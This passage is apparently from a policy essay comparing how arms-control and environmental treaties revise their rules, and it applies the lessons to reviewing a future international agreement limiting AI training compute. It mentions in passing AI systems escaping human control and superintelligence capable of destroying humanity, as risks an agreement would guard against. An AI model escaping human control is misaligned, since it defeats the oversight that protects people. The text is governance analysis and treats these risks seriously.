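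No parliament had to approve the new figure. Under Article 2(9)(d), quoted in the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, such decisions are "binding on all Parties" and normally take effect six months after the depositary circulates them. The first adjustments, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

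The parties to the Montreal Protocol need an amendment to introduce new kinds of obligation, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They often adopt adjustments and amendments at the same meeting. At Copenhagen in 1992 they adjusted the limits on CFCs for all parties and, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains, made amendments separately under the Vienna Convention, the protocol's parent treaty. That year's amendment introduced the controls on HCFCs, so the tighter HCFC cap of 1995 had no effect on a government that had not ratified the amendment.

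The parties have kept using both adjustments and amendments. In 2007 they used an adjustment to bring forward the end of HCFC use by ten years. In 2016 they agreed an amendment in Kigali to limit HFCs, which needed one because they warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows whether an outvoted government would comply. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, but other explanations for the consensus are at least as plausible. Companies found affordable substitutes, and a fund financed by richer countries covered many of developing countries' costs. An adjustment is also easier to accept than most of the texts that have divided NPT conferences, because it changes a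 number that applies to a whole group of countries and involves no accusation.

### The vote on who used chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons outright. Its 193 parties are all members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its rule for substantive decisions closely resembles the NPT's, except that the chair postpones a vote for 24 hours instead of 48, and the two-thirds in favour need not be a majority of all the states taking part. OPCW members have used this rule to make substantive decisions, and they have a permanent staff to carry them out.

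The most important vote followed a deadlock at the UN Security Council. OPCW fact-finders in Syria could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but their mandate did not let them say who. The Council created a joint UN–OPCW team in 2015 that did identify those responsible, blaming Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In November 2017, after the team had confirmed that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, as The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, recounts.

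Britain and its partners took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Under the convention, a special session needs the support of a third of the members. More than 64 supported this one, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018), and 152 states attended on 26 and 27 June 2018.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted on almost everything at their 2018 special session. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that they adopted the agenda by 98 votes to 9, whereas the NPT's parties had spent more than a week of their 2005 conference on theirs. Five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, failed with no more than 23 votes each. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions by McLeish's count in *Chemical weapons*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

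The draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast and received 82. It would also have passed under the NPT's stricter rule, which would have required at least 77, but the 82 states that voted for it were well under half of the OPCW's members.

India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana, Namibia and Uganda all voted against the decision. The opponents were thus a more mixed group than *Russia Envoy* (2018), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, suggests when it describes them as Russia, Iran, Syria and their allies. India was not simply following Moscow, since it had also voted against all five amendments.

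In paragraph 10 of the OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), members told the organisation's staff to identify who carried out attacks in Syria in cases where fact-finders had found that chemical weapons were likely used and the earlier joint team had not reported. Elsewhere, under paragraph 20, the OPCW can help only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks.

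Opponents had three main objections:

- Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that assigning blame is part of that power.
- Iran said the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to attribute attacks. Other opponents added that such a power would require an amendment.
- Syria listed eight reasons for its vote. Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, called the decision politicised, claimed that its sponsors had used "threat and intimidation", and predicted that it would deepen divisions and prove impossible to carry out.

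Russia's argument is the weakest, because the staff were to collect and report information and the decision penalized no one. The legal objection is more serious. Supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets members decide on any matter within the convention's scope and act to promote its purpose. That language is broad, but the convention does not mention attribution of this kind. Amending the convention is also much harder than winning a two-thirds vote, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment. Syria could have blocked the plan alone if members had treated it as an amendment. The choice of procedure therefore decided the outcome, and states that thought it was the wrong procedure had a reason to keep contesting the decision.

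The OPCW carried out the decision, despite Syria's claim that this was impossible. It set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which by May 2023 had published three reports on five cases. In each case the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons. After the first report, on attacks at Ltamenah in 2017, the OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn Syria, as HSToday reported. Members later withdrew some of Syria's privileges, because most of them considered its declarations of past chemical weapons work incomplete. The Syrian government kept calling the team illegal until it fell from power in December 2024. The new government has agreed to work with the OPCW.

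### Two reviews without a final document

The convention's review conferences are special sessions of the same body, so members could also adopt a final document by vote. By custom they use consensus, and they have failed to agree on a text at both reviews since the June decision.

The 2018 conference opened five months after the vote. According to McLeish, some delegations supported the decision, some opposed it, and a quiet third group either had no strong view or saw no way to reconcile the other two. Delegates provisionally agreed on many paragraphs before the talks broke down. The day before the conference ended, its chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a text in his own name. France then read out a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia read one on behalf of 26. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that Western countries had "killed" the draft with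 unacceptable last-minute wording.

Members met for their next review in The Hague from 15 to 19 May 2023. Russia and Syria objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. José Antonio Zabalgoitia of Mexico, who chaired the drafting, blamed limited time and "current global affairs" in his statement to the conference (OPCW, 2023), but also acknowledged a "fundamental divergence of views". The conference chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast of the Netherlands, also cited a lack of time.

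A lack of time was probably not the main problem. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* notes that van der Kwast announced the failure on the second-last day, when delegates could still have held more talks. PRIF (2023), a German peace research institute, also argued that a longer conference would not have changed the result. The positions had not moved since 2018.

Some members had considered voting on the final document, but others feared the political consequences, according to CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), one of a series of daily reports by the British observer Richard Guthrie. The conference did vote on a lesser matter, when three Eastern European states sought two vice-chair posts. Lithuania and North Macedonia beat Russia in a secret ballot. Jakob adds that some delegations were glad at the close that nobody had forced a vote on the final document.

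Their caution makes sense because the organisation meets every year. The majority had already secured the attribution team and could fund it at the annual session. Adopting the review by vote would have repeated a condemnation that most members had made elsewhere, and it would have ended the custom of consensus at reviews.

A failed review also does less damage to this convention than to the NPT. In November 2019, a year after the first failure, members added two new families of nerve agents, including the novichoks, to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Russia joined the consensus, although Britain had accused it of using a novichok in Salisbury in 2018. OPCW inspectors continued to oversee the destruction of declared stockpiles, which finished in 2023.

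### The Biological Weapons Convention's long deadlock

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

In the 1990s the parties tried to fix this by negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put American commercial and defence secrets at risk. At the review conference that December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year. When it resumed, they could agree only on yearly meetings, at which experts and diplomats discussed selected topics and took no decisions on verification.

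Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the Biological Weapons Convention's 2022 review conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The parties set up a working group with 60 meeting days over four years and a mandate that included compliance and verification. They also asked it to recommend how to establish two permanent mechanisms, one to advise on scientific developments and the other to help states cooperate on peaceful biology.

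The group works by consensus, and its chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, has colour-coded the draft to track progress. Green marks text that delegates have provisionally agreed in formal session, and yellow marks text agreed only in informal talks. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the two colours covered about three-quarters of the draft by the end of the February 2026 session. By late August they covered 93.5 per cent.

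The parties are further from agreement than the percentages suggest. Even green text binds nobody unless the parties adopt the whole document. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused to publicly confirm several yellow paragraphs they had accepted in private, which visibly frustrated Meyer. The remaining text also covers the hardest subjects, including whether verification measures must be legally binding.

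CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. But in August the United States also held up text on outside donors and how to choose scientific experts.

The parties also disagree about which meetings can take decisions and whether to require consensus. Some want the annual meeting of parties to take decisions so that the convention can keep up with advances in biology, while others want to reserve that power for the review conference every five years. Some delegations complain that consensus gives every state a veto, and others answer that cooperation between governments depends on consensus. Meyer set these questions aside in August so that work on other issues could continue.

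The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, and the group must report to the review conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to carry out parts of the report immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", as quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates are already wondering privately whether to use another forum.

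### What the outvoted states did

After the June 2018 vote, Russia and its partners continued their opposition by contesting the budget. In October the OPCW's Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included money for the attribution work. It received 27 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, which was one vote short of the two-thirds of all 41 members that it needed. The full membership passed it in November by 99 votes to 27. At the same session China and Russia proposed that a working group review the plans for carrying out the June decision, and lost by 82 votes to 30.

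Voting gave the majority a decision but changed nobody's mind, and states that oppose the team have contested its funding at later annual sessions too. They have lost, but members now have to vote on subjects they could otherwise settle quietly, and the dispute takes up time at every review.

The vote was not the only cause of the quarrel. Russia had already ended the earlier joint investigation with its veto in 2017. In April 2018, two months before the special session, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks and expelled them. Without the vote, members would probably still have fought over Syria at the 2018 and 2023 reviews, and there would have been no attribution team.

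None of the 24 states that opposed the decision has left the convention over it. The convention had 193 parties at the end of 2018 and the same number five years later. Russia also kept cooperating where its interests allowed, as in the agreement on novichoks. But this is only one case, and the outvoted states had good reason to stay. They could keep contesting the team's work as members, and leaving would have looked like an admission that they wanted chemical weapons.

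Outvoting a state would probably cause more problems if the majority needed that state to do something. The attribution team could work from samples, videos and witnesses without the Syrian government's help. But another OPCW team, which checks whether Syria declared all its weapons, needed access to the country, and a vote could not force Syria to grant it. In 2023 the Syrian authorities were still refusing a visa to the team's lead expert.

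## What an AI agreement's periodic review would have to do differently

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may develop. By late 2026 governments had drawn up a human rights convention on AI, set up a United Nations panel of experts with a yearly meeting, and announced a dialogue between the United States and China. Only researchers had drafted anything stricter. Each arrangement provides some way to revisit the subject, but in several a single government could hold up a change, as it can at an NPT review conference.

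### What exists in late 2026

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Governments outside Europe that helped write it may also join, and it takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The parties promise to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it sets no limit on what developers may build. Each party must report on its work within two years of joining, in a format the parties choose together. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government can block it by not replying.

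In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote, creating two bodies that cover only civilian AI. One is a scientific panel whose members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents the report to the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments launched on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

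The dialogue between the United States and China is newer and looser. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He named no schedule for reviewing any of this. After the meeting, he said the leaders had also agreed that humans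 must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement recorded this. NPT parties spent weeks of 2005 arguing over which earlier texts counted, and an unwritten understanding would be even harder to review.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar cap, agreed by China and the NATO states, and examines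 how the parties should loosen or end it.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | How often | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Conference of the parties | Whenever necessary, or when most parties or the Council's ministers ask | Consensus on its own rules; every party must accept an amendment |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | One report a year | Left to the panel |
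| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies, researchers and others | Once a year, for up to two days | Two co-chairs write a summary |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | First meeting due by November 2026 | Both must agree |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China; also a conference of all parties | Conference every three years | Consensus of the council; other parties may only recommend |
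| Proposal by Finke | A new organisation proposes terms and the parties decide | After five years, then perhaps after two more | Agreement of the parties, or of a named group of them |

### Whether the NPT's record carries over

The failures of the NPT conferences suggest a pessimistic argument about any AI agreement that needs regular review:

1. When parties decide by consensus, each of them has a veto.
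2. Parties use the veto over quarrels that began outside the agreement.
3. The parties to an AI agreement would also decide by consensus and would also have outside quarrels.
4. Reviews of the AI agreement would therefore stall.

Consensus gives every party a veto, but governments choose to work by consensus. The NPT's rules allow a vote, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have voted under theirs. People drafting AI rules have mostly chosen consensus anyway. Scher and colleagues want it because they think that the United States and China must both be able to rely on the agreement, and that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. They also cite the NPT as a precedent, since its parties have never amended it but have adapted it through consensus agreements at review conferences. That was a fair description up to 2010, but the parties have adopted no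 such agreement since.

The claim about outside disputes is only partly right. Regional disputes stopped the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026, but the disputes over Zaporizhzhia and Iran were also about inspections, which the NPT itself covers. The 2005 conference failed mainly over promises the parties had made under the treaty. In 2000 and 2010, the parties agreed on wording about their regional disputes. A better version of the claim is that a conference is at risk when a government would have to agree to a sentence that an opponent can use against it.

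Such sentences would be easy to find in an AI agreement. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the restrictions caused fresh friction around the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the parties would track AI chips and deny them to states that stay outside, so the chip dispute would be part of the agreement from the start. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as its own territory. The draft would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan, which is not an NPT party, accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. That might work for inspectors, but if a review conference had to report on compliance in Taiwan, China could object to a single word about Taiwan's status, much as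 Russia was expected to reject any text that questioned its claim to Crimea.

How closely an AI agreement would resemble the NPT also depends on who joins and what it covers. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out defence, and its parties must agree unanimously to invite any state that did not help write it. Its conference will probably face fewer outside disputes than the NPT's, but the convention avoids the questions that rival powers would be most likely to dispute. The UN Dialogue is open to everybody and gives them little to veto, because the co-chairs write the summary. That changes in 2027, when the co-chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings". The UN General Assembly did not specify what happens if one government refuses to agree.

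Supporters of a strict agreement can answer that fear would make governments more cooperative, but the NPT is better evidence of this for joining a treaty than for reviewing one. Finke assumes that the signatories would regard the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, and argues that states with such strong beliefs care less about sovereignty. His evidence is that the NPT's members accepted international inspections that had no precedent. But the same governments, just as worried about nuclear war, have failed to agree on a final document at four of the last five review conferences, including 2015, when the United States blocked it, and 2022, when Russia did.

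It is also far from certain that the leading states want an agreement. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, while Xi has called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A government that signed reluctantly would probably be quicker to use its veto.

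The argument therefore holds for a broad agreement that covers military rivals and adopts every text by consensus. It does not yet show how much a stalled review would matter.

### Why a stalled review would do more harm

The NPT's central promise, that non-nuclear-weapon states will not acquire nuclear weapons, means the same in 2026 as it did in 1970 and does not need updating. When inspectors needed wider access, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol outside the review conferences. The conferences' failures have done harm on other issues, namely submarines, attacks on power plants and disarmament dates.

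AI rules would age much faster because they would probably depend on numerical limits. Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and regulators can count the operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. They therefore propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for runs above 10^22. The number of operations is a proxy for how dangerous a system is, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

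Suppose the parties set a threshold equal to the world's largest training run on the day they sign, and do not revise it. The table shows how many times larger than the threshold the largest run would become if developers kept scaling up.

| Growth per year | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Threefold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Fourfold | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
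| Fivefold | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, and Scher and colleagues still cited that figure in November 2025. Over five years, the top of that range gives the much-quoted factor of 3,125 and the bottom gives 1,024. Both assume that the trend measured up to 2024 continues, which shortages of chips, money or electricity could prevent. But even if growth slowed to a doubling each year, the largest training run would be 32 times the threshold by the time of a five-yearly review.

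The practical effect depends on the kind of rule. If developers only have to report runs above the threshold, more and more developers will have to report. A company whose runs are always one-hundredth the size of the largest would start far below the threshold. After five years of fivefold annual growth, its runs would be 31 times the threshold, and inspectors would be reading reports that nobody had intended to require. Governments would then want to raise the threshold.

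Better training methods create pressure in the other direction, because they let developers build equally capable systems with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then after five years a run one thirty-second the size of the threshold would produce a system as capable as one that had just reached the threshold on signing day, and no one would have to report it. Parties who looked at the size of runs would find the old threshold too low, while parties who looked at what the systems could do would find it too high, so they could not assume they would agree on which way to move it.

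If everyone obeyed a cap on training runs, only improved methods would undermine it. Scher and colleagues try to slow those improvements by restricting research, but they concede that some progress may be impossible to stop. Under their proposal, technical staff would test newly trained systems to see whether the limit still made sense. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about four times the proposed limit, so the cap would start below existing practice and companies would press to raise it from the start. Requiring consensus for changes would help to resist that pressure, but it would make lowering the cap as hard as raising it.

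The parties could try to write a lasting ban like the NPT's, and the draft begins with one, a promise not to develop superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly wait to see whether a system met that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The permanent promise therefore depends on numerical limits that need review. Finke thinks that limits based on ability might one day not need such revisions, but that nobody has yet defined those abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around.

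### Meeting every year

A yearly meeting is the simplest improvement on the NPT's schedule. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would outgrow a fixed threshold by a factor of five between yearly meetings, compared with 125 between the three-yearly conferences that Scher and colleagues propose. They accept that three years may be too long. Even one year would be too long for some purposes. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a state outside the agreement could become a serious competitor between two yearly meetings. The parties would therefore also need a way to meet at short notice.

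However, frequent meetings do not produce decisions by themselves. The NPT's preparatory committees have never agreed on recommendations. An annual meeting would help only if it had the power to take decisions, like the one Canada proposed for the NPT. A failure to agree would then do less damage because the parties could try again the next year, but that might also make a government more willing to block agreement.

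### Letting technical staff change the numbers

Parties could instead leave the thresholds to experts. For example, a technical body could propose a new threshold that takes effect on a set date for every party that does not object in writing. A party that objects keeps the old threshold. No vote is needed, and no single government can block the change for the others.

Letting countries opt out of updates works well when the objectors matter little. Suppose a technical body lowers the reporting threshold, and companies in one country account for 60 per cent of the world's large training runs. If that country opts out, the new rule covers at most the other 40 per cent. Its closest rival would probably opt out too, being reluctant to accept a burden that the leader had refused. The parties could prevent this by providing that an update fails for everyone if the countries with most of the computing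 power reject it, but that would give those countries their veto back.

Scher and colleagues would instead let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would last only thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore restore the old threshold by withholding approval. This suits a sudden emergency, such as a training method that turns out to be far more powerful than expected. It doesn't help with a threshold that slowly becomes outdated, because a deadlocked council would leave the old number in place.

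The parties could change what happens in a deadlock. A new number could stand unless both council members rejected it, or the treaty could schedule yearly changes to the thresholds that take effect unless the parties decide otherwise. A government that wanted to block a change would then have to persuade others. The first option would be politically difficult because the two states whose consent matters most would have to agree in advance to let an official bind them on a subject they regard as vital to their security. A schedule would avoid that problem, but negotiators would have to guess the pace of progress years ahead, and the table above shows how far apart reasonable guesses can be.

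### Voting with two majorities

Another model is the ozone treaty's voting rule, which combines a two-thirds majority of all parties with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. For AI, the second group would probably be the states where developers train the most powerful systems. Two-thirds of all parties could not impose rules on the leading AI states without the support of most of them, and no single small state could block a change.

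The difficulty is deciding how large the group of leading AI states should be. If it had five members, three of them could outvote the United States or China. If it had only those two, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto again. A larger group would make decisions easier, but the outvoted state might then be the one whose cooperation the others need, as Syria was when the OPCW wanted to check its declarations. Inspectors could not verify a training run in a Chinese or American data centre if the host government kept them out.

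The parties would also have to decide which countries belong in the group, and membership would change as companies built data centres in new places. A rule based on measured computing power would update it automatically, but every government near the threshold would have a reason to dispute the measurements. This is easier under the ozone treaty, whose parties rarely argue about which of them are developing countries. That treaty also covers chemicals that had affordable substitutes, whereas no one has a substitute for the military advantage that governments hope to gain from AI.

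Requiring two majorities would probably work best for decisions that don't mainly target the leading states, such as the format of reports, how to alert others to incidents, or which safety tests count.

### A chair's summary in place of a negotiated text

The UN Dialogue already avoids the NPT's problem because it does not ask governments to adopt its main output. That output is a summary of each session by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A government that dislikes a sentence can complain about it but cannot block the document. Governments do not have to approve the scientific panel's report either.

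This would have produced a review at every NPT conference that failed. It did produce one in 2010, when the president issued the account of the past five years in his own name. It also reduces a problem Johnson noticed in 2000, when Iraq could help write the criticism of Iraq. If the parties to an AI agreement separated the record of past events from decisions about what to do next, a dispute about the past would not automatically stop them from setting a new threshold.

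The main objection to a summary is that nobody has to act on it, which is why Duarte refused to issue one in 2005. Co-chairs who want powerful states to cooperate may also play down a serious breach by describing it as a difference of views. Governments also seem to have wanted more than summaries, since the resolution calls for agreed "common understandings" in 2027.

For these reasons, a summary can replace the part of a review that records facts and disagreements, but not the part that changes obligations. The scientific panel is the better model for the facts because its forty members must disclose their conflicts of interest, although they are not allowed to recommend policy.

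### Letting the agreement expire

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties act. During those years a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely be allowed to train larger systems. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

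An expiry date puts pressure on governments to act, because the agreement lapses if they do nothing. The NPT's parties faced that pressure only once, in 1995. An expiry date might also make it easier for governments to join, because they could accept strict limits for a few years without deciding what they would want in twenty.

Finke himself lists objections to a fixed expiry date. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand rapidly, for example by stockpiling chips, so the danger would be delayed and then arrive all at once. Lobbyists would also know from the renewal date when to press governments. He rates a fixed expiry date as easy to verify but poor at tracking whether AI has become safer, since the date passes whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

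Another objection to an expiry date is that weaker states would have less bargaining power than they had in 1995. The strongest states wanted the NPT to continue, so weaker states could demand promises in return. A cap on AI training would restrict the strongest states most, and they would have less to fear from its end. They would still fear each other, but so did the United States and Russia, which extended New START for five years in 2021, only days before it was due to lapse, and then let it expire in 2026. An expiry date gives a veto to any government that wants the agreement to fail, because it can let the agreement lapse without objecting to anything.

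Under the UN General Assembly's milder arrangement for its own bodies, member states "may" decide at the session opening in September 2027 whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, but the resolution has no provision ending either one if they don't decide. A binding AI agreement could treat its core rules similarly and put expiry dates only on individual thresholds. If a threshold expired, the parties could fall back on a stricter one already written into the treaty. States that wanted looser limits would then have to negotiate for them, while those that wanted strict ones could wait.

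### Duties that others can check

Whatever the parties decide about voting, a review needs something to measure. Anyone could check some of the thirteen disarmament steps of 2000, such as ratifying a treaty, but there was no way to check others, such as relying less on nuclear weapons.

From the start, the leading AI states in an AI agreement could accept duties that others can check. They might declare the location and capacity of every large data centre, give notice of each training run above a threshold, and report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. Other parties could see whether a declaration arrived on time and compare it with satellite images or power use. Scher and colleagues include confidential yearly exchanges of this sort between Washington and Beijing in the early stages of their plan. Under their full treaty, the cap would fall hardest on the two leading states,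 because they train the largest systems. In this respect their proposal is better balanced than the NPT, which put the strict duties on the states without nuclear weapons.

The states that would have to report are the most likely to object, because details of a training run are valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. The draft would let American and Chinese inspectors read the other country's training code and data. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every large run in writing, so a dispute over chips could stop work at a data centre long before a review conference met.

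Reporting duties are also easy to neglect. Finke notes that governments had to submit new climate plans under the Paris Agreement in February 2025, and that only 57 of its 194 parties had done so by September. The duty was still useful because everybody could see which governments had missed the date, whereas NPT parties could not see which governments had failed to keep the pledge to reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

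Measures that are easy to count may also be the wrong ones to use. Finke considers relaxing the limits after a period without serious AI incidents. Governments could verify that fairly well, but a group that wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under strict limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. Expert judgment about whether developers can control their systems would be more relevant, though governments would argue about which experts to believe. A review that relied only on countable duties could find every party in compliance while the danger grew.

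### Whether a small club would do better

Limiting an AI agreement to a small group of powerful states might do little to make consensus more likely, despite the long record of failure among the NPT's 191 parties. Nuclear-weapon states account for five of the nine cases since 2000 in which a government blocked or held up an NPT agreement, so a group of the most powerful states would still include those most likely to block. Suppose that two leading states each had a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a text, and that 188 others each had a chance of one in a thousand, all independently. All 190 would agree about 53 per cent of the time, and the two alone would agree 64 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but leaving out the other states removes only a small part of the risk as long as most of it lies with the powerful ones.

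A club also lets two governments exchange secrets that neither would share with 190 governments, and trade concessions across subjects quickly. It may be the only option available, given Trump's hostility to global rules. The dialogue announced in September is such a club, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Clubs also lose the help of outsiders, who have sometimes rescued NPT negotiations. In 2000 a Norwegian moderated the talks on disarmament, and a Canadian carried drafts between the Americans and the Iraqis. A dialogue between two rivals has no third party to do these jobs. Two parties can also deadlock as thoroughly as the NPT's 191, as the end of New START showed.

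The club would also need the rest of the world to accept its rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They expect other states to join once they understand the danger, or under pressure. Only states that joined would get access to chips for permitted uses.

The other parties would have little influence in return. Under the draft, they may attend the conference held every three years and recommend amendments, but the Executive Council need not adopt them. The council can also amend the treaty by its own consensus, so the other parties could be bound by terms they had never accepted. A party that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Afterwards it could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack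 if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT can at least refuse a final document and, every five years, make the five nuclear-weapon states explain themselves in public.

Governments offered those terms might stay outside the club and get chips wherever they could, which would defeat its purpose. The draft allows the council to expand, so some of them could join it. The two founders could also let a small group set the emergency limits, while all parties received the technical findings, questioned the leading states every year, and voted on the rules about access to chips. The founders would then lose some control over chip supply, which is probably the part of the bargain they would be least willing to share.
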